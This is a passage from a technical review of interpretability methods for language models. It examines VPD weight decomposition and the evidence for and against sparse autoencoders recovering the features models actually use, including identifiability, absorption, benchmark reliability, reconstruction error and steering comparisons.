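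The number of pieces is stable, but the pieces themselves are not always the same. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its nearest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although transcoders trained on the final output scored no better than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, no single list of subcomponents is the definitive list of the network's basic units.

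### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a layer can spread a computation over several heads. VPD splits the query and key matrices of the whole layer, so a subcomponent can belong to many heads. If x is the vector at the current token and y the vector at an earlier one, a head's attention score before softmax is

score = Σ (V_q · x)(U_q · RU_k)(V_k · y)

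The sum runs over all pairs of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k, so each pair makes its own contribution to the score. The matrix R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, and U_q and U_k differ from head to head. Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the model's second attention layer, which has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, or 720 possible pairs.

One pair makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This result is better evidence for a shared computation than the size of the weights, which only shows that a subcomponent could affect several heads.

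The same query also pairs with a key that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, a few tokens back in some heads and many tokens back in others. The model could use this to close a bracket or continue a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't trace how later layers use it.

Another query subcomponent activates strongly on verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem", because the two keys it mainly interacts with respond to those words. It activates just as strongly after "she" or "they", but there is no matching key, so its activation alone is a misleading guide to when the model uses it. The mechanism also sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

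Some of the attention results don't fit the idea of sparse use. The query and key behind attention to recent tokens were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so this mechanism is almost always in use. The key for punctuation was important on 16% of tokens. VPD can evidently represent dense mechanisms, although its loss discourages them.

### Editing by hand and scaling up

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that makes the token "o" more likely, and the model then tended to produce a surprised face, ":o". The subcomponent rarely activates on colons in ordinary text, so the edit did far less damage than a rule that put an "o" after every colon would have done.

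Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby tokens, but the manual edit had fewer on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that a person can use a subcomponent to make a predictable edit, but not that this is the best way to edit a model.

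All of these results come from the developers of VPD, and they concern a very small model by current standards. The computation required is one obstacle to using the method on larger models. Going by the reported dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. That network would probably have to grow with the model, and deeper models may need a longer adversarial search. It is therefore unclear how well VPD works at larger scale.

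Even a perfect decomposition would only list the pieces of the weights in use. It wouldn't explain what the nonlinear functions do when several pieces act on the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between subcomponents with gradients, but the resulting graph isn't enough to calculate the model's output. They want a short description of the computation, and regard a short description of the weights as a stand-in for it.

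### Whether sparse use is found or assumed

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. The loss then rewards using as few subcomponents as possible, so the figure of 205 per token isn't by itself evidence of sparse use, and neither is an SAE's L0. The evidence has to come from how well the network works without the other subcomponents, and that depends on how strict the test is.

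In one example, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Six subcomponents are enough if they only have to work with all the others off, and they raise the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary can switch the others partly on, the probability falls below 0.0005. A set of 14 chosen with random masks also fails this test, while a set of 150 keeps the probability at 0.443 under it. The computation could look 25 times sparser under the weaker test, mostly because that test leaves out parts of the network that would otherwise make other words more likely.

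If the test is too strict, it could find no sparsity at all. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs. Together they usually add only about 0.3 in either direction, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. By this standard the network uses every circuit, even though their effects normally mostly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the adversary in their evaluation to one choice of r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting noise. They suggest basing the required strictness on the ablations that researchers want to perform. This is sensible, but it means that the number of mechanisms counted as in use depends partly on the researchers' purpose.

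A network can use its weights sparsely even when its neurons are dense. In Newgas's networks, every neuron helps to compute every AND, but one could split the first matrix into a piece for each input and the second into a piece for each output, with each piece touching all the neurons. With 3 of 100 inputs on, only 3 of the 100 input pieces would matter, and only 3 of the 4,950 output pieces, one for each pair of inputs that is on. Whether the network counts as sparse therefore depends on whether one counts neurons or pieces of the weights, and the sparsity of the pieces comes directly from the data.

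Taking a network apart by ablation requires sparse use, because ablation can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. If every input needed all 15 query subcomponents in the second attention layer, ablation would give no reason to prefer those 15 to the many other ways of splitting the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that without sparse use, nobody could take a network apart into separate functional units by any method, but that seems too strong. The network that adds eight numbers in pairs uses all seven of its units on every input, yet it is easy to take apart because each unit has only two inputs.

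## Do sparse autoencoders find features that the model has?

Even if the sparse-feature view is right and every activation in a layer is a sum of a few fixed directions, an SAE trained on that layer might not find them. Several dictionaries can fit the activations equally well, the encoder can be too simple to compute the right latents, and a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one. An SAE's failure therefore doesn't by itself count against sparse features.

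### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it, apart from the order and scale of its directions. An easier question is whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a code with at most m active latents is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2m directions that sums to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent.

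For example, the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be. The activation (3, 4) has two codes, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5).

The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute, so a 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions. A code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to five active latents, far below the 32 to 150 that SAEs commonly use. Many codes with more than five may still be unique, because the theorem covers the worst case.

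Identifying the dictionary itself requires stronger assumptions. For example, if two features always occur together at equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and no method can recover the two directions from the activations alone. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for unique codes.

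### What a one-step encoder can't compute

A standard SAE encoder can't always find the right codes, even when the dictionary is correct and the codes are unique. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder that multiplies by one matrix and then applies a simple nonlinearity must get some codes wrong. The proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at most K features are active at once, with K at least 2, and that the directions are spread out well enough for compressed sensing to recover the codes. An SAE "amortises" the search for a code by learning one quick rule for all inputs, and the amortisation gap is the difference between the codes this rule produces and the best ones.

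Three directions at 120° to one another show why one step isn't enough. Suppose each feature is either off or on at strength one, and at most two are on. Every activation then has exactly one code. The latent for the first feature should be 1 at (1, 0), where only that feature is on, and at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), where one of the others is on too. A latent's value before the ReLU is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. If such a function equals 1 at three points that aren't on a line, it equals 1 everywhere in the plane, so the latent would also be 1 when the first feature is off.

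The theorem covers all possible combinations of K features and doesn't establish how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover features under more specific conditions. In their experiments on artificial data, more elaborate encoders inferred the codes much more accurately with little extra computation. On GPT-2, these encoders also produced more interpretable features.

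A better encoder isn't necessarily more faithful to the model, however, because it could recover variables that the model's own one-step neurons can't read.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE recovers the features' values as well as their directions. They studied a simpler SAE than those used in practice. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, it has no biases, and its loss has no sparsity penalty. They also assumed that the features are independent and equally common, and that any overlaps between them are negative, as in the pairs and some of the polygons of the toy model. They proved that the SAE recovers both directions and values if features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Otherwise, even an SAE with the correct directions can return values that are too small, or miss features completely.

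In one of their examples, three features at 120° have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Only part of this error comes from the SAE. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The SAE's own error is returning (0.3, 0, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0).

Cui and colleagues conclude that complete recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. Their proofs don't establish this for most SAEs in use, which have biases and separate encoder weights. They also leave open how good recovery can be when features are rare but several occur at once, the case that matters for language models.

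### Absorption and hedging

An SAE can also learn the wrong directions. Suppose a model has an "animal" direction a and a "bird" direction b, which are perpendicular and have length one. The word "cat" produces the activation a, and "sparrow" produces a + b. An SAE could have a latent for each direction, or it could have one latent that writes a and another that writes a + b:

| Active latents | Dictionary a, b | Dictionary a, a + b |
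|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 |
| Average, if both are equally common | 1.5 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second uses fewer latents. To do so, its "animal" latent has to switch off for birds. A standard encoder can do this because (a − b) · h, where h is the activation, is 1 for a cat and 0 for a sparrow.

Chanin and colleagues named this effect absorption in 2024. The bird latent has absorbed part of the animal feature, so anyone who used the animal latent to detect animals would miss every bird, even though the label "animal" would fit all the examples that activate the latent. The model still represents the sparrow as an animal, so an inactive latent doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

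Absorption happens when one feature implies another. Hedging, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2025, only requires features to be correlated, and happens when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone half the time and together with feature 2 the other half. Both have strength one, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points along feature 1, the squared error is 0 when feature 1 occurs alone and 1 when both occur, for an average of 0.5. If the latent's direction combines 0.8 of feature 1 with 0.6 of feature 2, the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.2. Training would therefore lead to the mixture, even though it corresponds to neither feature.

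### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that something similar happens when an SAE has enough latents but can't use enough of them at once. They made artificial data with five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE with the correct dictionary but limited its L0 to 1.8, training changed the dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component instead. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry subtracts a little of the direction for Harry Potter.

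A larger example had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting this error against L0, where the correct SAE would look worse.

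When L0 was too high, some latents were also mixed, but many others were correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between an SAE's decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. For the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents also classified text best around that level. Publicly available SAEs often have an L0 below 100, so many may be too sparse.

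The estimate is rough. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. Small overlaps are also a questionable sign of correctness, because features that tend to occur together may really have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found.

Gemma probably doesn't have 200 separate features active at once, all equally strong and in random directions. If it did, the noise in each readout would be about √(200/2304), or 0.29, by the earlier formula, because its activations have 2,304 dimensions. With a threshold of 0.5, a dictionary of 32,768 latents would then produce about 1,500 false alarms per token. The features could differ greatly in strength, or their directions could be arranged better than random ones. Alternatively, several latents could describe different parts of one shape, so the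 model would be using fewer than 200 units.

### Testing recovery on known features

The larger experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had 50 features in 100 dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the problem much harder by putting 3,200 features with random directions into 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. Besides TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, they tested Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

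In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. When their frequencies varied, the SAEs explained about 71%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

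The SAEs in the second version found mostly the common features, which helps explain the low percentages. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times that any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE could therefore describe most of a typical activation while missing most of the features. That might be acceptable for summarising what a model usually does, but it's a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous feature.

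The test may also be harder than a real layer. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the noise in a one-step readout is about √(20/100), or 0.45, which is higher than in the Gemma example. But TopK's near-perfect score with equal frequencies shows that the dictionary was recoverable, so this noise can't fully explain the lower scores of the other three.

TopK isn't a general solution, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment with artificial data, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK lost its advantage on the activations of a real language model.

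### Autoencoders with random parts

There is no list of correct features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when training can change only part of it. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three versions partly frozen at random values. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| Version | What training could change | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
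|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and decoder directions within 37° of where they started | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and activation thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, for example to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies some latents from one word to another and checks whether only the intended fact changes. After a successful edit from Paris to Tokyo, the model might output "Japan" as the country Paris is in but still output "French" as the language its people speak.

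Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One AI model described a latent from the text that activated it most strongly, and another used the description to predict where else the latent would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 87% for the best frozen one.

The frozen SAEs therefore came close to the fully trained SAE on interpretability, probing and editing, but no single version did so on all three. The frozen decoder had the best probing score of these versions but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score but did worse at probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

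None of the versions was completely random either. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on that. The random directions in the table also came from a distribution fitted to Gemma's activations. The explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when the directions were chosen uniformly instead.

A latent in the soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot about a feature even though most of its direction stays random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37° of any of the random directions is practically zero. But a latent doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful. Suppose a latent starts in direction r, which is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to a feature f. Training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f, which is still within the 37° limit and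 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 37° to 18°, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The scores for probing and editing fell less, from 0.66 to 0.64 and from 0.73 to 0.68. Even at 18°, a latent could have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

The frozen-encoder result is harder to explain away, because each latent responds to a random direction and training sets only its threshold. Even so, about 30% of these latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. One reason is that the activations come from a trained model, which probably gives similar text similar activations, so even a random direction can separate one kind of text from another. Another is that when one chooses the best of 73,728 latents for a task, some will fit by chance.

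The editing scores need a similar correction. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In the later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, and in Llama 0.53. The frozen SAEs had similar scores there, but this is little evidence that they work as well as the fully trained ones, because no version scored much better than an edit that does nothing.

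Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right. The experiment shows that an SAE can get good scores without learning the correct directions, but it doesn't show that fully trained SAEs have failed to learn them.

### Random models and different starting points

Heap and colleagues randomised the transformer instead and trained the SAE normally. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings, SAEs had similar overall scores whether the transformer was random or trained.

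This is less surprising given that text has structure before any model processes it. Even a transformer with random weights gives each word its own vector. An SAE could learn one latent for each common word, and the description "the word *dog*" would perfectly predict the activity of the latent for "dog". This latent would get as high an interpretability score as one for sarcasm, even though a sarcasm latent presumably requires a trained model.

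Defenders of SAEs can therefore reply that features from trained and random models can get equal interpretability scores without being equally sophisticated. To support this, they would have to show that SAEs on trained models find more latents that depend on context, or that the trained model uses its latents in ways that a random model doesn't. High interpretability scores alone can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

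Researchers can also check whether SAEs agree with one another. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* connects this check to identifiability. If the activations determine the dictionary, training from different starting points should give the same latents in a different order. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs learn different features when only the random starting point changes.

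But differences between SAEs don't prove that their latents are wrong. Suppose a model has a million features that are equally easy to find, and each SAE has room for 100,000. Two SAEs would share only about 10,000 features by chance, even if every latent in both were correct. Two SAEs can also find the same circle but divide it differently, as in the earlier example with 20 latents.

Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct either, because every run could learn the same mixed latents. When L0 is too low, these have a lower loss than correct ones. Comparing runs is useful mainly for identifying doubtful latents. If a latent appears in only one of ten runs, researchers should be cautious about treating it as a basic part of the model.

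Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs don't find canonical units of analysis, meaning a single set of features that researchers could treat as the model's basic parts. With the coloured shapes, this can happen even without random variation, because a smaller SAE might learn the colours and shapes separately while a larger one learns their combinations.

One response is to choose the dictionary that suits the task. Someone who wants to detect red squares may prefer a single latent for the combination, while someone studying how the model handles colour needs separate latents for colour and shape. This is a reasonable way to use SAEs, but it means giving up the claim that their latents are the units in which the model computes. Matryoshka SAEs instead include broad and narrow features in one nested dictionary. This avoids choosing a single size, but it still can't show which level the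 model uses.

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

To judge whether a new SAE design is an improvement, researchers need tests that distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, includes tests of interpretability, probing and editing. Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random choices. From the variation in scores, he estimated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them. The required difference was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. Trained and frozen SAEs differ by 0.03 on both tests, which is enough to detect with single runs for interpretability but would need repeated runs for probing.

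Next, Chanin tested SAEs at many points during training. On two of the benchmarks, scores fell as training went on. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that doctors are men. It then deletes the latents related to gender and measures whether the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one category and checks that other categories are unaffected. Both declines appeared when the tests deleted 500 latents.

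Chanin regards this as a fault in the tests. That is plausible, because the first test's scores also became negatively correlated with true quality on artificial data when the test deleted many latents. But the SAEs had an L0 of 50 or 100, and he and Garriga-Alonso had earlier estimated that the right L0 for that layer was about 200. They also proved that training with too low an L0 moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary, so some of the decline could be real.

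The tests were especially poor at comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three starting points each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can favour a wrong dictionary over the correct one.

The most reliable alternative was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. Larger tests like this would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't solve the problem raised by frozen SAEs, which is that a latent can classify text well without being a variable the model uses.

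### Testbeds with known answers

This problem doesn't arise with artificial data, because the correct features are known. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso introduced in 2026, includes the correlations and hierarchies that cause absorption and hedging. In its main version, 10,880 of the 16,384 features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

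When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again did best. With k = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Raising k to 100 improved all four, which fits the warning against setting L0 too low. But at k = 100, BatchTopK still had an average similarity of only 0.49, although it explained 89% of the variance.

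Artificial data may differ from a language model in ways that matter. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore designed a small language model with known sparse parts and trained it on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. The neurons score 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.61 for those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

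Each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight active directions from a fixed list of 8,192, which is exactly the form an SAE assumes. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer's outputs with the correct dictionary size and L0. It reconstructed the outputs well, with an error of 3.8% of the variance, but the average similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest latent was only 0.47. A random dictionary of the same size would score about 0.24.

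A transcoder trained on the same layer scored 0.71 and had about a quarter of the error. It also outperformed the SAE when its sparsity settings differed from the model's, so its advantage didn't depend on copying the MLP's design. The SAE is trained only on the layer's output, while the transcoder also uses the layer's input, which seems to rule out many wrong dictionaries.

This is the clearest case of an SAE failing even though the sparsity hypothesis is true. The layer adds up a few directions from a large dictionary, and the right L0 is known, but the SAE still recovers the directions poorly. So if an SAE trained on an ordinary transformer gives unstable or misleading latents, we can't conclude that the transformer has no sparse features. Good scores don't show that the features exist either, given the results from random transformers and frozen SAEs.

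The researchers also used the same model to test more directly whether dense networks can imitate larger sparse ones. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Its error was 7.8% of the variance. The activity associated with each sparse neuron was concentrated on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for example, responded to body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

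So compressing sparse features can produce the polysemantic neurons that researchers see in ordinary models. But the dense network was trained to copy a sparse one, and ordinary transformers are not. To test whether ordinary transformers also contain sparse features, researchers could train SAEs on this dense copy and on an ordinary layer with the same size and reconstruction error, then compare the SAEs' errors. If the errors on the ordinary layer contained structure missing from those on the copy, imperfect SAE training could not fully explain them.

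## How much of the model do sparse features leave out?

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, so its latents could all be correct and still explain a layer poorly. If sparse features are enough to explain a network, what they leave out should be small, and the network should work about as well without it.

### Measuring what is missing

The simplest measure of completeness is the fraction of variance explained:

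variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The fraction of variance explained measures the size of the error but not its importance. Suppose one entry of an activation has a variance of 90 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. An SAE that reconstructs the first entry perfectly and sets the others to their averages explains 90% of the variance. If later layers rely almost entirely on the other ten, the reconstruction loses almost all the information those layers use.

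A second measure is the model's loss when it runs on ĥ instead of h. To judge whether the loss has risen a lot, researchers often compare it with the loss after setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when the residual stream is zeroed and to 2.18 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. The SAE then recovers 98.2% of the loss. But loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If each doubling of compute lowers it by 3%, a model trained with about a seventh of the compute would also have a loss of 2.18.

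*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reported the same score of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on this SAE's reconstructions, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The other 90% presumably gave GPT-4 many of the abilities that distinguish it from weaker models. Ability isn't proportional to compute, though, so this doesn't mean that the SAE captures 10% of what GPT-4 does.

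The SAE also replaced the activations of only one layer. Explaining the whole model would require reconstructing the activations of many layers, and the errors could add up. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error when the number of active latents stays fixed, so accurate reconstruction may get harder as models grow.

Gao and colleagues also found that more latents might never remove all of the error. Their curves fitted the data much better with a constant term for the error that would remain however large the SAE became. In their formula for GPT-4, this floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. These numbers are uncertain, since a separate fit based on compute gives a floor of 9%. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

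### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of experiments, they tried to use a linear map to predict the error vector, h − ĥ, from the activation h.

Whether an SAE's error is a linear function of the activation h can help show what caused it. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, and the SAE has latents for only two. The error is always the third feature's part of h, which is a linear function of h. A latent that ignores weak activations causes a nonlinear error. If its threshold is 0.5, the error is 0.4 when the feature has strength 0.4, but 0 when it has strength 0.6.

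Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and h was only about 0.5, so the maps weren't just correcting for shrinkage, which would have made the two point in nearly the same direction.

Engels and colleagues call the rest of the error nonlinear. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the size of this error hardly changed as the SAEs grew, as long as L0 stayed the same. The table gives values calculated from their fitted curves for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents.

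| Number of latents | Total unexplained variance | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The last row assumes that the trends continue. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as the SAEs grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

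To test whether linear and nonlinear error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They also tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of each kind of error. When a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are either on or off, each feature that is on adds a fixed amount to the squared length, so a linear function can predict it. The prediction was nearly perfect for whole activations, but notably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. Both tests suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer features left to learn, although the differences between the new SAEs were small.

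The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the amount they added.

One possible cause of the nonlinear error is the SAE's simple encoder, which can miss the best sparse code. Engels and colleagues tested this by searching for a better code for each activation, with the same dictionary and L0. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error barely changed. They suggest that some of the nonlinear error may come from nonlinear functions of features, which an SAE might never learn.

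Another explanation is that L0 was too low. If 200 features are active and the SAE can use only 60, it has to drop most of them, and it drops different ones on different tokens. The resulting error isn't a linear function of the activation, and neither a larger dictionary nor a better search at the same L0 would remove it. The nonlinear error did fall when L0 rose, which fits this explanation. A constant nonlinear error is therefore good evidence that larger dictionaries alone won't be enough, but weaker evidence that the model uses something other than sparse features.

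### Latents that are almost always on

Some of the linear error also seems to remain however many latents the SAE has, and dense features could explain this. A sparsity limit suits features that are usually off, but a variable present at every token always uses one of the 60 latents allowed to be active. If such variables spread their variance evenly over 1,000 dimensions, 60 perpendicular directions chosen in advance would capture only 6% of it. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small extra channel without a sparsity limit.

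Ordinary SAEs also learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether these are training artefacts or real features. Some settings make dense latents unavoidable. In one of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, 512 of the 2,048 latents were active on each token, so the average latent had to be active on a quarter of all tokens, regardless of the model's features. Settings can't fully explain dense latents in a wide, sparse SAE. If 60 of 131,072 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on about 0.05% of tokens. A latent that is active on half of them probably corresponds to a direction along which activations vary a lot, although the model may not use that direction.

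Models also have real variables that are nearly always present, such as the character count in wrapped text. An SAE can make such variables look stranger than they are, because its latents can't be negative. A variable that takes both positive and negative values needs two latents that point in opposite directions. Each might be active on about half of all tokens and be hard to interpret without the other.

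Discarding latents just because they are dense would therefore be a mistake. A few dense variables would be a small exception to the theory of sparse features, but a more serious one if they accounted for a large share of the model's computation.

### Detecting known concepts

If latents match the variables a model uses, they should be good for detecting what the model represents and for changing what it does. Researchers have therefore compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. These comparisons are indirect evidence, because a method can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

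In sparse probing, researchers train a classifier that uses only a few latents. The latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can only make the activation's information easier to find, for example when there are few labelled examples.

How well SAE latents do at classification depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues found that single latents did much better than single entries of the residual stream on 61 classification tasks, but this is a weak baseline because the residual stream's axes have no special status. An ordinary linear probe is a fairer baseline because it can use any direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results for SAE classifiers compared with probes that used only the last token's activation. They also describe a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes that combined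 latents from all the tokens in a text seemed to have an advantage. That advantage shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because both studies looked at ways of combining tokens.

### Steering

Steering means editing activations to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and finetuning on two Gemma 2 models. A method might have to make the model mention baseball while it answers an unrelated question. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. In *AxBench*, asking for the concept in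 the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and steering with SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.
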